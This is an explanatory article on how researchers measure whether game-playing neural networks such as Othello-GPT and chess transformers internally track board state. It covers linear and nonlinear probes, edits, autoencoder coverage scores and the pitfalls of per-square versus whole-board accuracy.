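# Measuring how completely a game-playing network tracks the state of its game

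## What it means for a game network to track the state

A game network is a neural network trained on a game or puzzle. Most of the game networks that researchers have studied for state tracking are transformers trained to predict the next move from the moves so far. The state is everything about the current position that determines which moves are legal. These networks are not shown the board, but researchers have found that some of them build an internal record of the state anyway, and have developed ways to read and alter that record. Measuring how complete the record is requires separate work from showing that it exists, partly because "complete" can mean at least three things. Most of the evidence comes from Othello and chess.

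### The rules of Othello

Black and White play Othello on an 8×8 board. The game starts with four discs on the central squares, two of each colour, with matching colours on a diagonal. Black moves first. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* allow a player to place a disc on an empty square only if the new disc and another of the same colour enclose an unbroken line of one or more enemy discs, running across, down or diagonally. The player then flips every enclosed disc to their own colour. A player must pass if they have no legal move, and may not pass otherwise. The game ends when neither side can move.

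The federation's sample game shows why this makes the board hard to follow from a list of moves. At the start, White has D4 and E5, and Black has E4 and D5. Black opens at C4. The white disc on D4 is then between black discs on C4 and E4, so Black flips it. White replies at C3, which puts D4 on the diagonal between white discs on C3 and E5, and White flips it back. D4 has changed colour twice in two moves, although neither player has placed a disc there. If White had chosen C5 or E3, the other two legal replies, D4 would have stayed black.

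The occupied squares are easy to get from the list of moves, because a square is full if someone has played on it or if it is one of the central four. The colours are harder, because they depend on every flip so far, in order. Passes add another difficulty, since the usual list of moves leaves them out and whoever reads it has to infer that one side moved twice.

### Othello-GPT

Most of this work studies Othello-GPT, a network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained to predict legal Othello moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). They took the idea from Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, who had trained transformers on lists of chess moves (*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, 2022). Othello has simpler rules and a simpler state than chess, but its game tree is still far too large to memorise.

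Othello-GPT's only input is the list of squares played. The list can contain 60 different entries, one for each square outside the centre. The network starts from random weights, so even the fact that two squares are neighbours has to come out of the training data. (Anyone comparing transcripts should know that Li and colleagues start from a mirrored position. Their possible opening moves are C5, D6, E3 and F4, where the federation's are C4, D3, E6 and F5, so a game written in one convention is illegal in the other from its first move.)

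For training, Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves. In such games any legal move may come next, so the best prediction spreads its probability over all the legal moves and gives none to illegal ones. A network trained on expert games can instead do well by guessing what a good player would do.

Li and colleagues tested the network on games from outside the training set, checking at each step whether its most probable next move was legal. The top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% before training. A second copy, trained on roughly 112,000 championship games, had an illegal top prediction 5.17% of the time. The two training sets differ in both size and style of play, so either difference could explain the second copy's higher error rate.

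Li and colleagues tested whether the network had memorised games by training it on a different set of 20 million games, leaving out every game that began with one particular move of the four possible openings. This removed a quarter of the game tree. The network's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time, which rules out recall of whole transcripts.

Later measurements show slightly worse performance. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, ran the released network on 1,000 new random games and found that its top prediction was legal in 58,958 of 58,992 positions, or 99.94%. Right after a pass the rate was 98.67%, so illegal predictions were more than twenty times as common there as overall. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability the network gives to illegal moves, including when its top prediction is legal. That share is low for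 most of the game but rises to 7.1% at move 58.

A network may track the state only partially, because it can predict most legal moves with local rules that fail in some positions. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) think Othello-GPT probably works this way (*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*). In chess, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) found that for most of their networks, at least one method of choosing adversarial move sequences exposed errors nearly every time (*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*).

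### Activations, probes and edits

Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers. It first converts each move in the list into a vector of 512 numbers. Each layer then updates every vector, mixing in information from earlier moves only. The vectors that each layer produces, one per input position, are the network's activations. A final step uses the last vector of the last layer to compute a score for each of the 60 playable squares.

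For a list of 59 moves, the longest input Othello-GPT accepts, the eight layers produce about 242,000 numbers. If the network keeps a record of the board, the record is somewhere in there, but nothing marks any of the numbers as "D4 is white". Researchers find out with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one feature of the state from the activations. The procedure is simple:

1. Run the network on many games and save its activations at a chosen layer after each move. The network itself stays frozen throughout.
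2. Replay the same games in an ordinary Othello program to get the true board after each move.
3. Train the probe to predict the contents of a square from the saved vector.
4. Score the probe on positions it did not train on.

A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the 512 numbers for each possible answer (empty, black or white for an Othello square) and picks the answer with the largest sum. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer, so it can do more computation itself. Li and colleagues got their best results with nonlinear probes, the most accurate of which misclassified 1.7% of squares.

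A good probe score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that later layers use it. To test whether they do, researchers change the activations to represent a different board, an intervention called an edit. They then let the network finish its computation and check whether its predicted moves suit the new board or the old one. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) describes an edit made when the network is about to move a white pawn from C2. Karvonen subtracts from the activations the vector that a linear probe associates with a pawn on that square, and leaves the list of moves unchanged. If the network relies on the information the probe reads, it should now predict moves that are legal on a board without that pawn.

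### Three meanings of "how completely"

A network can make legal moves almost all the time without tracking the state of the game, so its rate of legal moves is not a reliable measure of tracking. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model which allows exactly the valid next moves in every position also allows exactly the valid continuations of the game, which is the paper's definition of recovering the world behind the data. Nearly exact prediction of next moves does not guarantee this. The paper's counterexample is a version of Connect-4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven has no information about the board. But a column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of possible boards with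 no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, and every move the model can make on those boards is legal.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that even perfect behaviour is not enough to show that a network has a model of its game. They point out that a lookup table could predict tic-tac-toe perfectly, yet it seems unhelpful to say that the table has a model of the game. They therefore look for the model in the network's internals. Looking there raises three separate questions about completeness.

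A game's state has many parts, and a network may record only some of them. Suppose a probe can correctly read the contents of all 64 squares from a chess network's activations, in openings and endgames alike, but the activations contain no information about whether a king has moved. A king that has moved can no longer castle, even if it returns to its original square, so two boards that look identical can allow different moves. This network records the board accurately throughout the game, but its record of the state is incomplete because the legal moves also depend on whether the king has moved.

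A network may track the state in some kinds of position but not in others, and an average over ordinary games can hide a total failure in a rare kind. Suppose an Othello network records each disc as belonging either to the player to move or to the opponent, and its computation treats turns as strictly alternating. Right after a pass, it has the owner of every disc wrong. If 20 of 1,000 test positions follow a pass, each with 50 discs on the board, and the other 980 are read perfectly, the probe misreads 1,000 of 64,000 squares. Its accuracy is 98.4% overall and at least 98% on every square, even though the network loses track of the game after a pass. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a model that holds only for some states of the world a local world model.

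A network can hold a complete record of the board without using it. For example, the first 256 numbers of each activation vector could hold a flawless copy of the board, in every kind of position, while the later layers read only the other 256, which hold a collection of local rules. A probe trained on the whole vector would get a perfect score, but editing the copy of the board would not change the network's predictions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe this split in general form and define the opposite extreme, in which the record is causally complete. If *z* is the activations, *g*(*z*) is the board that the probe reads from them, and *f*(*z*) is the output that the rest of the network computes from them, then the record is causally complete when some function *φ* satisfies *f*(*z*) = *φ*(*g*(*z*)), so that any two sets of activations with the same decoded board lead to the same output.

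Real networks satisfy such equations only approximately. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept this, but add that a network with an approximate fit may mix a world model with assorted heuristics. They cite Othello-GPT, in which researchers have found both.

### Networks that receive moves and networks that receive the board

The significance of a probe result also depends on the network's input. A move-fed network, such as Othello-GPT, receives only the moves and has to work out the board from them. Following the rules literally would take up to 60 updates, each depending on the one before, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers in which to compute the board and choose a move. A comment under Lin and colleagues' post adds that a transformer cannot compute each board from the finished previous one, because the previous board is ready only after the layer that would need it. Othello-GPT therefore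 does not replay the game in the ordinary way, one move at a time.

Karvonen's chess networks also take moves as input, reading ordinary game notation one character at a time. They were trained on 16 million human games and choose legal moves 99.6% of the time with 8 layers and 99.8% with 16. This is some evidence that a network trained on enough human games can avoid the poor legal-move rate of the championship Othello-GPT, although chess and Othello are different games.

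Even when a network's input consists of moves, their format can reveal part of the state. In Karvonen's notation, "2.Nf3" identifies the moving piece as a knight, and the move number helps to show whose turn it is. Toshniwal and colleagues use a notation that gives only the start and end squares, "g1f3", so the network has to infer that the piece on g1 is a knight. In some of their training runs, they also inserted the piece type before a random share of the moves, which helped a good deal when training data was scarce. A network trained that way has had direct hints about the state, so a high tracking score from it doesn't mean the same thing as a high score from a network trained without them.

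A board-fed network receives the board itself as input. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines one such network, the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which assigns one input position to each of the 64 squares. The network doesn't need to reconstruct the board, so it can only keep the information it receives, lose some of it across its layers, or derive something new from it. A probe that detects a knight on f3 in Leela's early layers mostly recovers the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg exclude such cases by calling a world model "learned" only if no comparably simple function could read it directly from the input.

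The interesting features of a network that takes the board as input are therefore the ones it derives. Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict the best move two turns ahead from Leela's activations. They used difficult puzzles that Leela solves and where it finds a single best line, and the probe was right 92% of the time.

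## Listing the features of the state and scoring them

Every completeness score is the share of some list of features that the network tracks, so a network can score 100% if the list omits a feature it no longer tracks, such as castling rights. Researchers therefore have to decide on the list before they train a probe, and readers need the list to interpret the score.

### What belongs on the list

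In Othello the list has 65 entries: one for each of the 64 squares, which can be empty, black or white, and one for whose turn it is. The turn needs its own entry because players sometimes have to pass, so counting moves can give the wrong player. Cao and colleagues determine the turn by replaying each game in an Othello program. Counting is especially risky when discs are labeled as the mover's or the opponent's, because after one pass every disc's label is wrong, and a network that makes the same mistake gets a perfect score.

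Chess needs a longer list. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, built a benchmark that scores the complete state of a chess game after every move. They divide the state into 75 labels:

| Part of the state | Labels | Possible values | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board squares | 64 | 13 each: empty, or one of six piece types in two colours | Where the pieces are |
| Side to move | 1 | White or Black | Which pieces may move |
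| Castling rights | 4 | Yes or no | Each side may castle towards either wing until the king or that wing's rook moves |
| En passant file | 1 | 9: none, or a to h | A pawn that has just advanced two squares may be open to a special capture, for one move only |
| En passant rank | 1 | 3: none, 3 or 6 | Same capture |
| Halfmove clock | 2 | 256 each (two bytes of one number) | Counts moves since the last capture or pawn move, for draws |
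| Fullmove number | 2 | 256 each | Numbers the turns of the game |

Some of these labels are redundant. The en passant rank follows from the side to move, and both the side to move and the fullmove number follow from the length of the input. The list also leaves out the earlier positions that decide draws by repetition. Neither counter affects which moves are legal until a draw ends the game, so a list meant for testing legal moves can stop at 71 labels.

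For a maze, the list of features is mostly walls. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023), Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues trained transformers to write out the shortest path through a maze. The input lists every pair of connected cells in random order, then the start and the target. The researchers trained a separate linear probe to detect a wall on each of the four sides of every cell. All the probes read the same activation vector, taken at the marker that begins the path. In the best models, the probes were more than 90% accurate.

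On a 6×6 grid this gives 36 × 4 = 144 entries, but 24 of them are outer walls, which every maze has. A probe gets those right by always predicting "wall", so an average of 90% over all 144 entries means only 88% on the other 120. Those 120 describe just 60 possible walls, because neighbouring cells share a side. The input also lists the connections explicitly, so the network only has to gather them into one vector. An Othello network has to do much more to find the colour of a disc.

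A list also fixes the units researchers look for, and a network may use different ones. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) examined two further maze transformers without assuming how they would represent the maze. One had a single internal feature for each connection between cells. The other had two features for each connection, one specific to it and one nearly the same for all connections. In Sudoku, *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* describes an 8-layer transformer that organises its information by row, column and box rather than by cell. A cell-by-cell list could give such a network a low score even if its record of the board were complete.

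### Features that follow from the state

Derived features, which can be worked out from the full position, need a separate list. One example in chess is a pin, where a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it, usually the king, to capture. A network may represent the position perfectly without computing the pins, so counting missing pins as gaps in the state would understate how well it tracks the game.

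Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained linear probes on a chess network and scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. The probes scored 0.98 for the pieces on the board, but only 0.67 for pins, 0.68 for forks (one piece attacking two at once) and 0.66 for whether the player to move can capture the opposing queen. The researchers suggest that the network does not represent the last three features linearly, and leave open whether it represents them in some other way.

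The same paper classes castling rights and en passant as strategy, along with pins and forks. Castling rights and en passant belong with the state, because neither can be worked out from the current board alone. The probes scored 1.00 for castling rights and 0.96 for en passant, although a probe on an untrained copy of the network scored 0.89 for castling rights. An average over the whole strategy category would mix gaps in the network's record of the state with calculations it may not need.

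### The full list in use

Walker and Lyons trained networks to output all 75 labels after every move of 10 million human games from the Lichess website. They trained the networks directly on the labels rather than probing next-move predictors. Their results therefore show how well a network can learn to track a chess game when trained to do so, but not what a next-move predictor records about the game.

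They compared a transformer, which can look back at every earlier move, with three recurrent networks, which carry a fixed-size summary forward and update it after each move. The three are called SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. The main score is the share of positions in which all 75 labels are correct. At about 3 million parameters, the transformer managed this in 26.69% of positions from new human games, and the recurrent networks in 41% to 52%. At 35 to 43 million parameters they all came close to 100%, but only on human games:

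| Network | Human games | Random games cut to human lengths | Full-length random games | Full-length random games, without counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% | 81.10% |
| SLiCE | 99.95% | 96.60% | 73.46% | 84.64% |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.03% | 81.13% | 92.01% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 98.71% | 61.19% | 87.43% |

Memorised openings don't explain the results on human games. About 17% of the test positions follow a sequence of moves that also occurs in the training data, but when Walker and Lyons removed those positions, every large network still got at least 99.93% of the rest exactly right. New moves don't explain the drop in accuracy on random games, because every move in those games also occurs in the training data.

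Game length probably explains much of it. Training games average about 68 positions and the full-length random games about 329, so the networks have to track positions long after the point where most training games ended. Between moves 400 and 420, counting each side's moves separately, the transformer got 0.04% of positions exactly right.

The last two columns show that the ranking depends on which features are listed. Gated DeltaNet ranks last on the full list but second when the two counters are left out. Its counters were right in only 65.92% of positions, while its side to move, castling rights and en passant labels were all right in 99.93%. Someone who wants to know whether a network can be relied on for legal moves would rank these four networks differently from someone who wants the complete official description of the position.

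Walker and Lyons also report the share of games in which the network makes no mistakes at all. Mamba-3 tracked 99.76% of human games perfectly, 89.38% of the shortened random games and 10.83% of the full-length ones. This score is the strictest of the usual ones, and it depends heavily on game length.

### Scores for a square, a feature and a whole board

Suppose a probe reads *N* test positions. The simplest score is

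per-square accuracy = correctly named squares ÷ (64 × *N*).

This works well when the answers are fairly balanced. For a rare feature it can be close to meaningless. If an en passant capture is available in 100 of 10,000 positions, a probe that always answers "no" is 99% accurate. Precision and recall avoid this problem by ignoring the cases where the probe correctly answers "no":

- precision = true alarms ÷ all alarms
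- recall = true alarms ÷ all positions that have the feature
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A feature is present in 100 of 10,000 cases. A probe that flags 90 cases, 80 of them correctly, has a precision of 80/90, or 89%, a recall of 80/100, or 80%, and an F1 of 0.84. Its accuracy is 99.7%, only slightly higher than the 99% of a probe that never flags the feature and so has a recall of zero.

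Whole-board accuracy is the number of positions in which all 64 squares are right, divided by *N*. It is the natural score for a claim that a network tracks the board, since a single misread disc can change which moves are legal. It is much lower than per-square accuracy. If errors were independent and equally likely on every square, a per-square accuracy of *p* would give a whole-board accuracy of *p*⁶⁴. The table compares *p*⁶⁴ with the lowest and highest possible values.

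| Per-square accuracy | Wrong squares per board, on average | Whole-board accuracy if errors are independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.6% | 0.26 | 77% | 74% | 99.6% |
| 99% | 0.64 | 53% | 36% | 99% |
| 98% | 1.28 | 27% | 0% | 98% |

The share of boards that are entirely correct is lowest when the errors are spread across as many boards as possible, and highest when they are all in a few boards that are wrong on all 64 squares. A per-square accuracy of 98% could therefore mean that no board is entirely correct or that almost every board is.

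### Why whole-board accuracy has to be measured

A network's errors tend to come in groups. In Othello, one move can flip a whole line of discs, so a network that misses the flip gets several squares wrong at once. If discs are labelled relative to the player to move, a mistake about whose turn it is reverses every label. In chess, missing a move produces two errors, because the piece stays on its old square and is absent from its new one. Mistakes also persist, because most squares stay the same from one move to the next.

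In the figures for Chess-World-Model, the smallest transformer got 95.83% of individual labels right on human games. If errors were independent, it would get all 75 labels right in about 4% of positions (0.9583⁷⁵), but Walker and Lyons measured 26.69%. Differences in difficulty between labels can't explain the gap, because with independent errors they would push the figure below 4%. The errors must be concentrated in some positions, leaving others without any.

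The estimate can also be far too high. Between moves 240 and 260 of the random games, the largest Gated DeltaNet got 98.60% of labels right. If errors were independent, 35% of positions would be fully correct, but only 13% were. Counters that are nearly always wrong would produce this pattern, because one wrong label in every position lowers per-label accuracy by only 1.3 points but leaves no position fully correct.

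Two networks can rank differently depending on whether the score counts correct labels or fully correct positions. On full-length random games, a mid-sized SLiCE got 99.45% of labels right and the largest transformer got 99.33%, but the transformer got every label right in 72.93% of positions, compared with 70.85% for the SLiCE.

Error bars also need to account for the dependence between positions from the same game. Walker and Lyons did this by resampling complete games 10,000 times and recomputing the score each time. Resampling single positions would count one long-lasting mistake as many separate pieces of evidence, which would usually make the error bars too narrow.

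Whole-board accuracy treats all mistakes alike, including those that make no difference to play. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues propose an alternative in *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025). They ask a language model to write down the position after a list of chess moves, then compare the sequences of moves that are legal from the written position with those that are legal from the true one. A misplaced piece that blocks nothing has little effect on the score. The score takes a lot of computation and depends on how many moves ahead the comparison goes. It is a useful supplement for judging how serious the errors are, but the count of fully correct boards is easier to interpret as a measure of completeness.

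### Karvonen's chess network

Researchers measured whether chess networks track the pieces before they used probes to do so. Toshniwal and colleagues gave a network the moves so far, followed by the letter for a piece type, such as "N" for knight, and checked whether the square it predicted next held a knight that could move. This only works for networks trained on games that include such letters. With 200,000 training games, the predicted square was correct every time when the piece was of the type that moved next in the real game, and 99.6% of the time for other types. With 15,000 games, the first figure fell to 91.3%. The test covers one piece type at a time and leaves out pawns, so it can't produce a whole-board score.

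Karvonen used probes on every square. The Othello networks trained on human games had done poorly. Karvonen suspected a shortage of data and trained the chess networks on about 120 times as many games, taken from Lichess. One chess network has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other has 16 layers and 50 million parameters. Both produce vectors of 512 numbers. Karvonen checked a sample of 100 games, and none matched a training game beyond the tenth turn.

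Karvonen trained a linear probe for each layer and square, with 512 × 13 weights to cover the square's 13 possible contents. The labels are relative, so there is one set of 64 probes for White's moves and another for Black's. Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on 10,000 more, none of which the networks had trained on. The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly at layer 12 of the 16-layer network and 99.1% at layer 6 of the 8-layer network.

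Under the limits worked out above, a per-square accuracy of 99.6% means a whole-board accuracy between 74% and 99.6%, and 99.1% means one between 42% and 99.1%. These ranges are wide even though both per-square figures are close to 100%. The figures also cover only the 64 squares, not castling rights or en passant.

The score also depends on where in the input the activations are read. Karvonen's networks take one character at a time, so some activations fall halfway through a move such as "Nf3", where there is no true board to compare with. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues therefore read the activations only at the full stop after each move number, when White is about to move. For networks that use start and end squares, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* reads them at the last item of each move, which is the destination square or, if a pawn promotes, the new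 piece. Scoring a probe at every character would mix up how well the network tracks the board with how quickly it updates its record partway through a move.

### Coverage and board reconstruction

A probe looks for features that someone has already named. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no such names, is a second network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. Each vector in the set is called a feature, and it is either active or inactive for a given input. Karvonen and colleagues used chess and Othello to evaluate these autoencoders because they could compare the learned features with a known list of facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3". They defined two scores for the evaluation.

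Coverage measures whether each fact has a feature of its own. A feature counts as active when its value exceeds some fraction *t* of its maximum. For every fact on the list, the calculation takes the feature and the fraction that give the highest F1, and coverage is the average of these best values:

coverage = (1/|*G*|) × Σ max F1(feature *i* at threshold *t*, fact *g*),

where the sum runs over all facts *g* in the list *G* and the maximum is over *i* and *t*. A coverage of 1 means that every fact has a feature which detects it perfectly.

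Board reconstruction allows several features to share the work:

1. On 1,000 games, find all the facts that each feature detects with a precision of at least 0.95.
2. On 1,000 other games, mark a fact as true whenever at least one of its precise features is active.
3. Compute the F1 of the resulting board against the true board, and average over positions.

The two scores can differ greatly. Suppose a knight is on f3 in 1,000 positions, and three features each detect a different 300 of them without any false alarms. Each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.3, which gives an F1 of 0.46, so the knight contributes 0.46 to coverage. Together the three features detect 900 of the 1,000 knights, which gives an F1 of 0.95. Karvonen and colleagues found many features like these, which respond to a combination such as a pawn on e4 with a knight on f3.

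| Game and score | Best autoencoder | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, board reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, board reconstruction | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A linear probe reads nearly all of the chess board from the same activations the autoencoder uses, so the autoencoder's coverage of 0.48 understates how much the network tracks. Both scores were designed to grade autoencoders, and they give only a lower bound on what the network records. They also depend on which facts are listed. Karvonen and colleagues score 768 piece facts in chess and 128 disc facts in Othello, and leave out empty squares. Cao and colleagues include empty squares, which makes 192 facts for Othello, and apply a single threshold to all of them. Coverage figures from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

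Karvonen and colleagues also leave out pieces that are still on their starting squares. Early in a game most pieces haven't moved, so the length of the input is enough to guess much of the board. Linear probes find very little information about the board in the first layer of the chess network, yet an autoencoder trained on that layer had a reconstruction score of 0.52 when unmoved pieces were included. Without them, the score was 0.01. For the linear probe, leaving out both empty squares and unmoved pieces lowered F1 only from 0.99 to 0.98, so its high score also holds for pieces that have moved.

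A similar correction is possible for Othello, where the list of moves shows which squares are empty. Cao and colleagues' linear probe classifies 99.4% of squares correctly at the layer they use for most of their work. Their test positions contain 34.5 discs on average. If all the probe's errors are discs assigned the wrong colour, it classifies 98.9% of the discs correctly.

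## Choosing between linear and nonlinear probes

Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations after layer 7 of Othello-GPT, which classified 77.8% of squares correctly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports 99.6% for linear probes on the same network. Both sets of probes used the same formula and number of weights. The main difference was that Nanda and colleagues labelled each disc by its owner instead of its colour. A low probe score can therefore come from the labels, even when the network has recorded the board almost perfectly.

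### The two formulas

Let *x* be the 512 numbers that Othello-GPT produces at one layer after one move. A linear probe for one square computes

*p* = softmax(*Wx*),

where *W* is a table of 3 × 512 weights and the softmax function turns the three weighted sums into probabilities that add up to 1. The probe has 1,536 weights for one square, which makes 98,304 for the whole board.

Adding the same amount to all three sums leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between the sums matter. A linear probe therefore effectively uses two directions per square. For instance, one could separate empty squares from occupied ones, and the other could separate the two players' discs.

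A nonlinear probe puts a hidden layer of *H* units in between:

*p* = softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*)).

Here *W*₂ has *H* × 512 weights, *W*₁ has 3 × *H*, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Without ReLU, *W*₁ and *W*₂ would multiply into a single table and the probe would be linear again. The probe has 515 × *H* weights in total. With *H* = 128 hidden units, it has 65,920 weights for one square, about 43 times as many as the linear probe.

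### The case for each probe

A linear probe can do very little computation itself. Karvonen points out that the contents of a chess board are not a weighted sum of the moves, so if a linear probe can read them, the network must have converted the moves into a board state. The same reasoning applies to the colours of Othello discs. But whether an Othello square is occupied is a weighted sum of the moves, so a linear probe that only finds the empty squares provides almost no evidence of tracking.

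Linear probes are also easier to use afterwards, because each one supplies directions that researchers can add or subtract to edit the board.

Nonlinear probes are useful because a network may store information in a form that no weighted sum of its activations can recover. Later layers could still use that information, since they contain nonlinear steps. If a linear probe fails, the information may be missing, or it may be present in a form that only a nonlinear probe can recover.

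A nonlinear probe may compute the board state itself instead of reading it from the network. In the extreme case, a very large probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and replay the game, so it would report the board perfectly even if the network did no tracking at all. Li and colleagues found that their nonlinear probes became more accurate as they added hidden units, and took this to mean that a larger probe can capture more of what the network represents. But a larger probe can also compute more, and accuracy alone can't separate the two explanations. Control tasks help by measuring how much a probe can learn on its own.

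### How new labels changed the result

Li and colleagues labelled every square as black, white or empty. Their best linear probes were wrong on 20.4% of squares and their best nonlinear probes on 1.7%. Across 100 runs with different random seeds, the error rates for this network had standard deviations below 0.1 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap. They concluded that any record the network had of the board was not in a simple linear form.

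An error rate of 20.4% is worse than it sounds. On average over a game, about 47% of squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the disc colours at random would be wrong on about 26.5% of squares. The linear probes were identifying the empty squares but doing only a little better than chance on the colours.

Nanda and colleagues kept the linear probe and changed the labels to a relative encoding, in which each disc belongs either to the player to move or to the opponent. This table shows the accuracy of their probes next to those of Li and colleagues, who used black, white and empty:

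| After layer | Linear probe, colours | Nonlinear probe, colours | Linear probe, relative encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1% | 88.7% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 79.5% | 92.5% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 95.2% | 97.2% |
| 4 | 79.4% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 78.9% | 97.6% | 99.0% |
| 6 | 78.4% | 98.2% | 99.4% |
| 7 | 77.8% | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| 8 | 76.9% | 95.4% | 99.5% |

With the right labels, the linear probe beats the nonlinear one at every layer, with far less capacity to compute anything itself.

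Anyone checking these figures against the original should note how the layers are numbered. Nanda and colleagues number their columns from 0 to 7, and column 0 should be the vector before the first layer. That vector contains only the latest move and its position in the sequence, which is far too little information to classify 90.9% of squares correctly, so the figures for the relative encoding almost certainly belong to layers 1 to 8. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, number their layers from 1 to 8, and their accuracies for the same labels match these figures to within 0.1 percentage points at every layer. They trained their own eight-layer network, so their work is also an independent replication. With the old colour labels, their linear probes never exceeded 75.8% accuracy.

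### Why colour is not a weighted sum

Suppose the network records two facts about a disc on D4: whether it belongs to the player to move, and whose turn it is. Together they determine its colour:

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | Black |
| Black | Opponent | White |
| White | Player to move | White |
| White | Opponent | Black |

Let *m* be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. A linear probe for colour needs a sum *am* + *bt* + *c* that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones.

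The two rows with a black disc require *a* + *b* + *c* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0. Adding them gives 2*c* > 0. The two rows with a white disc require *a* − *b* + *c* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0. Adding these gives 2*c* < 0, so no choice of weights satisfies all four inequalities. A probe with three classes has the same problem, because it decides between black and white by the difference between two weighted sums, which is itself a weighted sum.

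A nonlinear probe needs only two hidden units to get around this. The sum ReLU(*m* + *t*) + ReLU(−*m* − *t*) is 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one. The nonlinear probes that Li and colleagues trained may well have done something like this, reading the owner and the turn from the activations and combining them into a colour. If so, the owner and the turn were in the activations, but the probes themselves computed the colour.

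The relative encoding also suits the task, because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players and the rule for a legal move is the same for each. Nanda and colleagues and Hazineh and colleagues found signs of this encoding in the network's attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier moves. Many heads attend only to every second move, so they collect one player's moves. Hazineh and colleagues classified more than 99% of the heads in layers 3 and 4 as this type.

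If a nonlinear probe does much better than a linear one, it is worth trying other labels before concluding that the network represents the game state nonlinearly. Holding a suspected factor constant can show what the labels are missing. For example, if Black is to move in every position, "black" and "belongs to the player to move" are the same label. Separate linear probes for colour should therefore work on Black's turns and on White's turns, even though a single linear probe for both fails.

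Whether a representation counts as linear depends on the label the probe is trained to predict. In an example from Nanda and colleagues, a network that predicts gravity might store the squared distance between two objects, because gravity depends on that quantity. A linear probe would then fit the squared distance perfectly and the distance less well, although the network contains the same information about both.

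Once a linear probe works, researchers can check whether the network holds a second linear record of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports 99.4% accuracy for linear probes after layer 5, trained on 50,000 games and tested on 10,000. The researchers then removed each probe's two directions from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Its accuracy was 33%, which they took as evidence that the network has no second copy of the board. The result points that way, but 33% is strangely low, because a probe with no information could be right on about 47% of squares by always answering "empty". Unless the 33% gives each of the three classes equal weight, the new probe did worse than it should have, perhaps because its training failed. The test also can't rule out a second copy that only a nonlinear probe could read.

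### Training and testing the probes

Within the basic procedure of saving activations, training probes and scoring them on new positions, three choices need care:

1. Divide whole games, not single positions, into training, validation and test sets. Use games that the network itself did not train on.
2. Read the vector at the latest move, since earlier vectors can't reflect later moves.
3. Train one probe per square and layer, and use the validation games to decide when to stop training and which layer to report.

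Splitting the data by game matters because neighbouring positions in a game are very similar. Li and colleagues describe a random 80/20 split of pairs of activations and square contents, but don't mention keeping games together. If the split is by position, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that the training set contains at least one of the positions immediately before and after a given mid-game test position. A probe with enough weights can then score well by memorising games.

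This doesn't seem to have inflated the figures much. Nanda and colleagues tested the same kind of nonlinear probe on 1,000 separate games, and their results peaked at 98.7%, slightly above the 98.3% that Li and colleagues reported. But a wider probe or a smaller set of games would inflate the figures more, and splitting the data by game takes no extra work.

Even a split by game leaves some overlap at the start. Black has four possible first moves and White has three replies to each, so only 12 sequences are possible after two moves, and any reasonably large training set will contain all of them. Accuracy in the opening is therefore weak evidence of how well a probe handles new positions, so it is best to report it separately.

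Linear probes need little data compared with training a network. Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games available, but their probes stopped improving after about 100,000 training samples. The researchers used 512 validation games to decide when to stop training. Karvonen trained chess probes with five passes through the training games.

Each square has its own probe, but researchers can train all 64 at once as a single 512 × 64 × 3 array of weights. The probes share no weights, so the result is the same as training them one by one.

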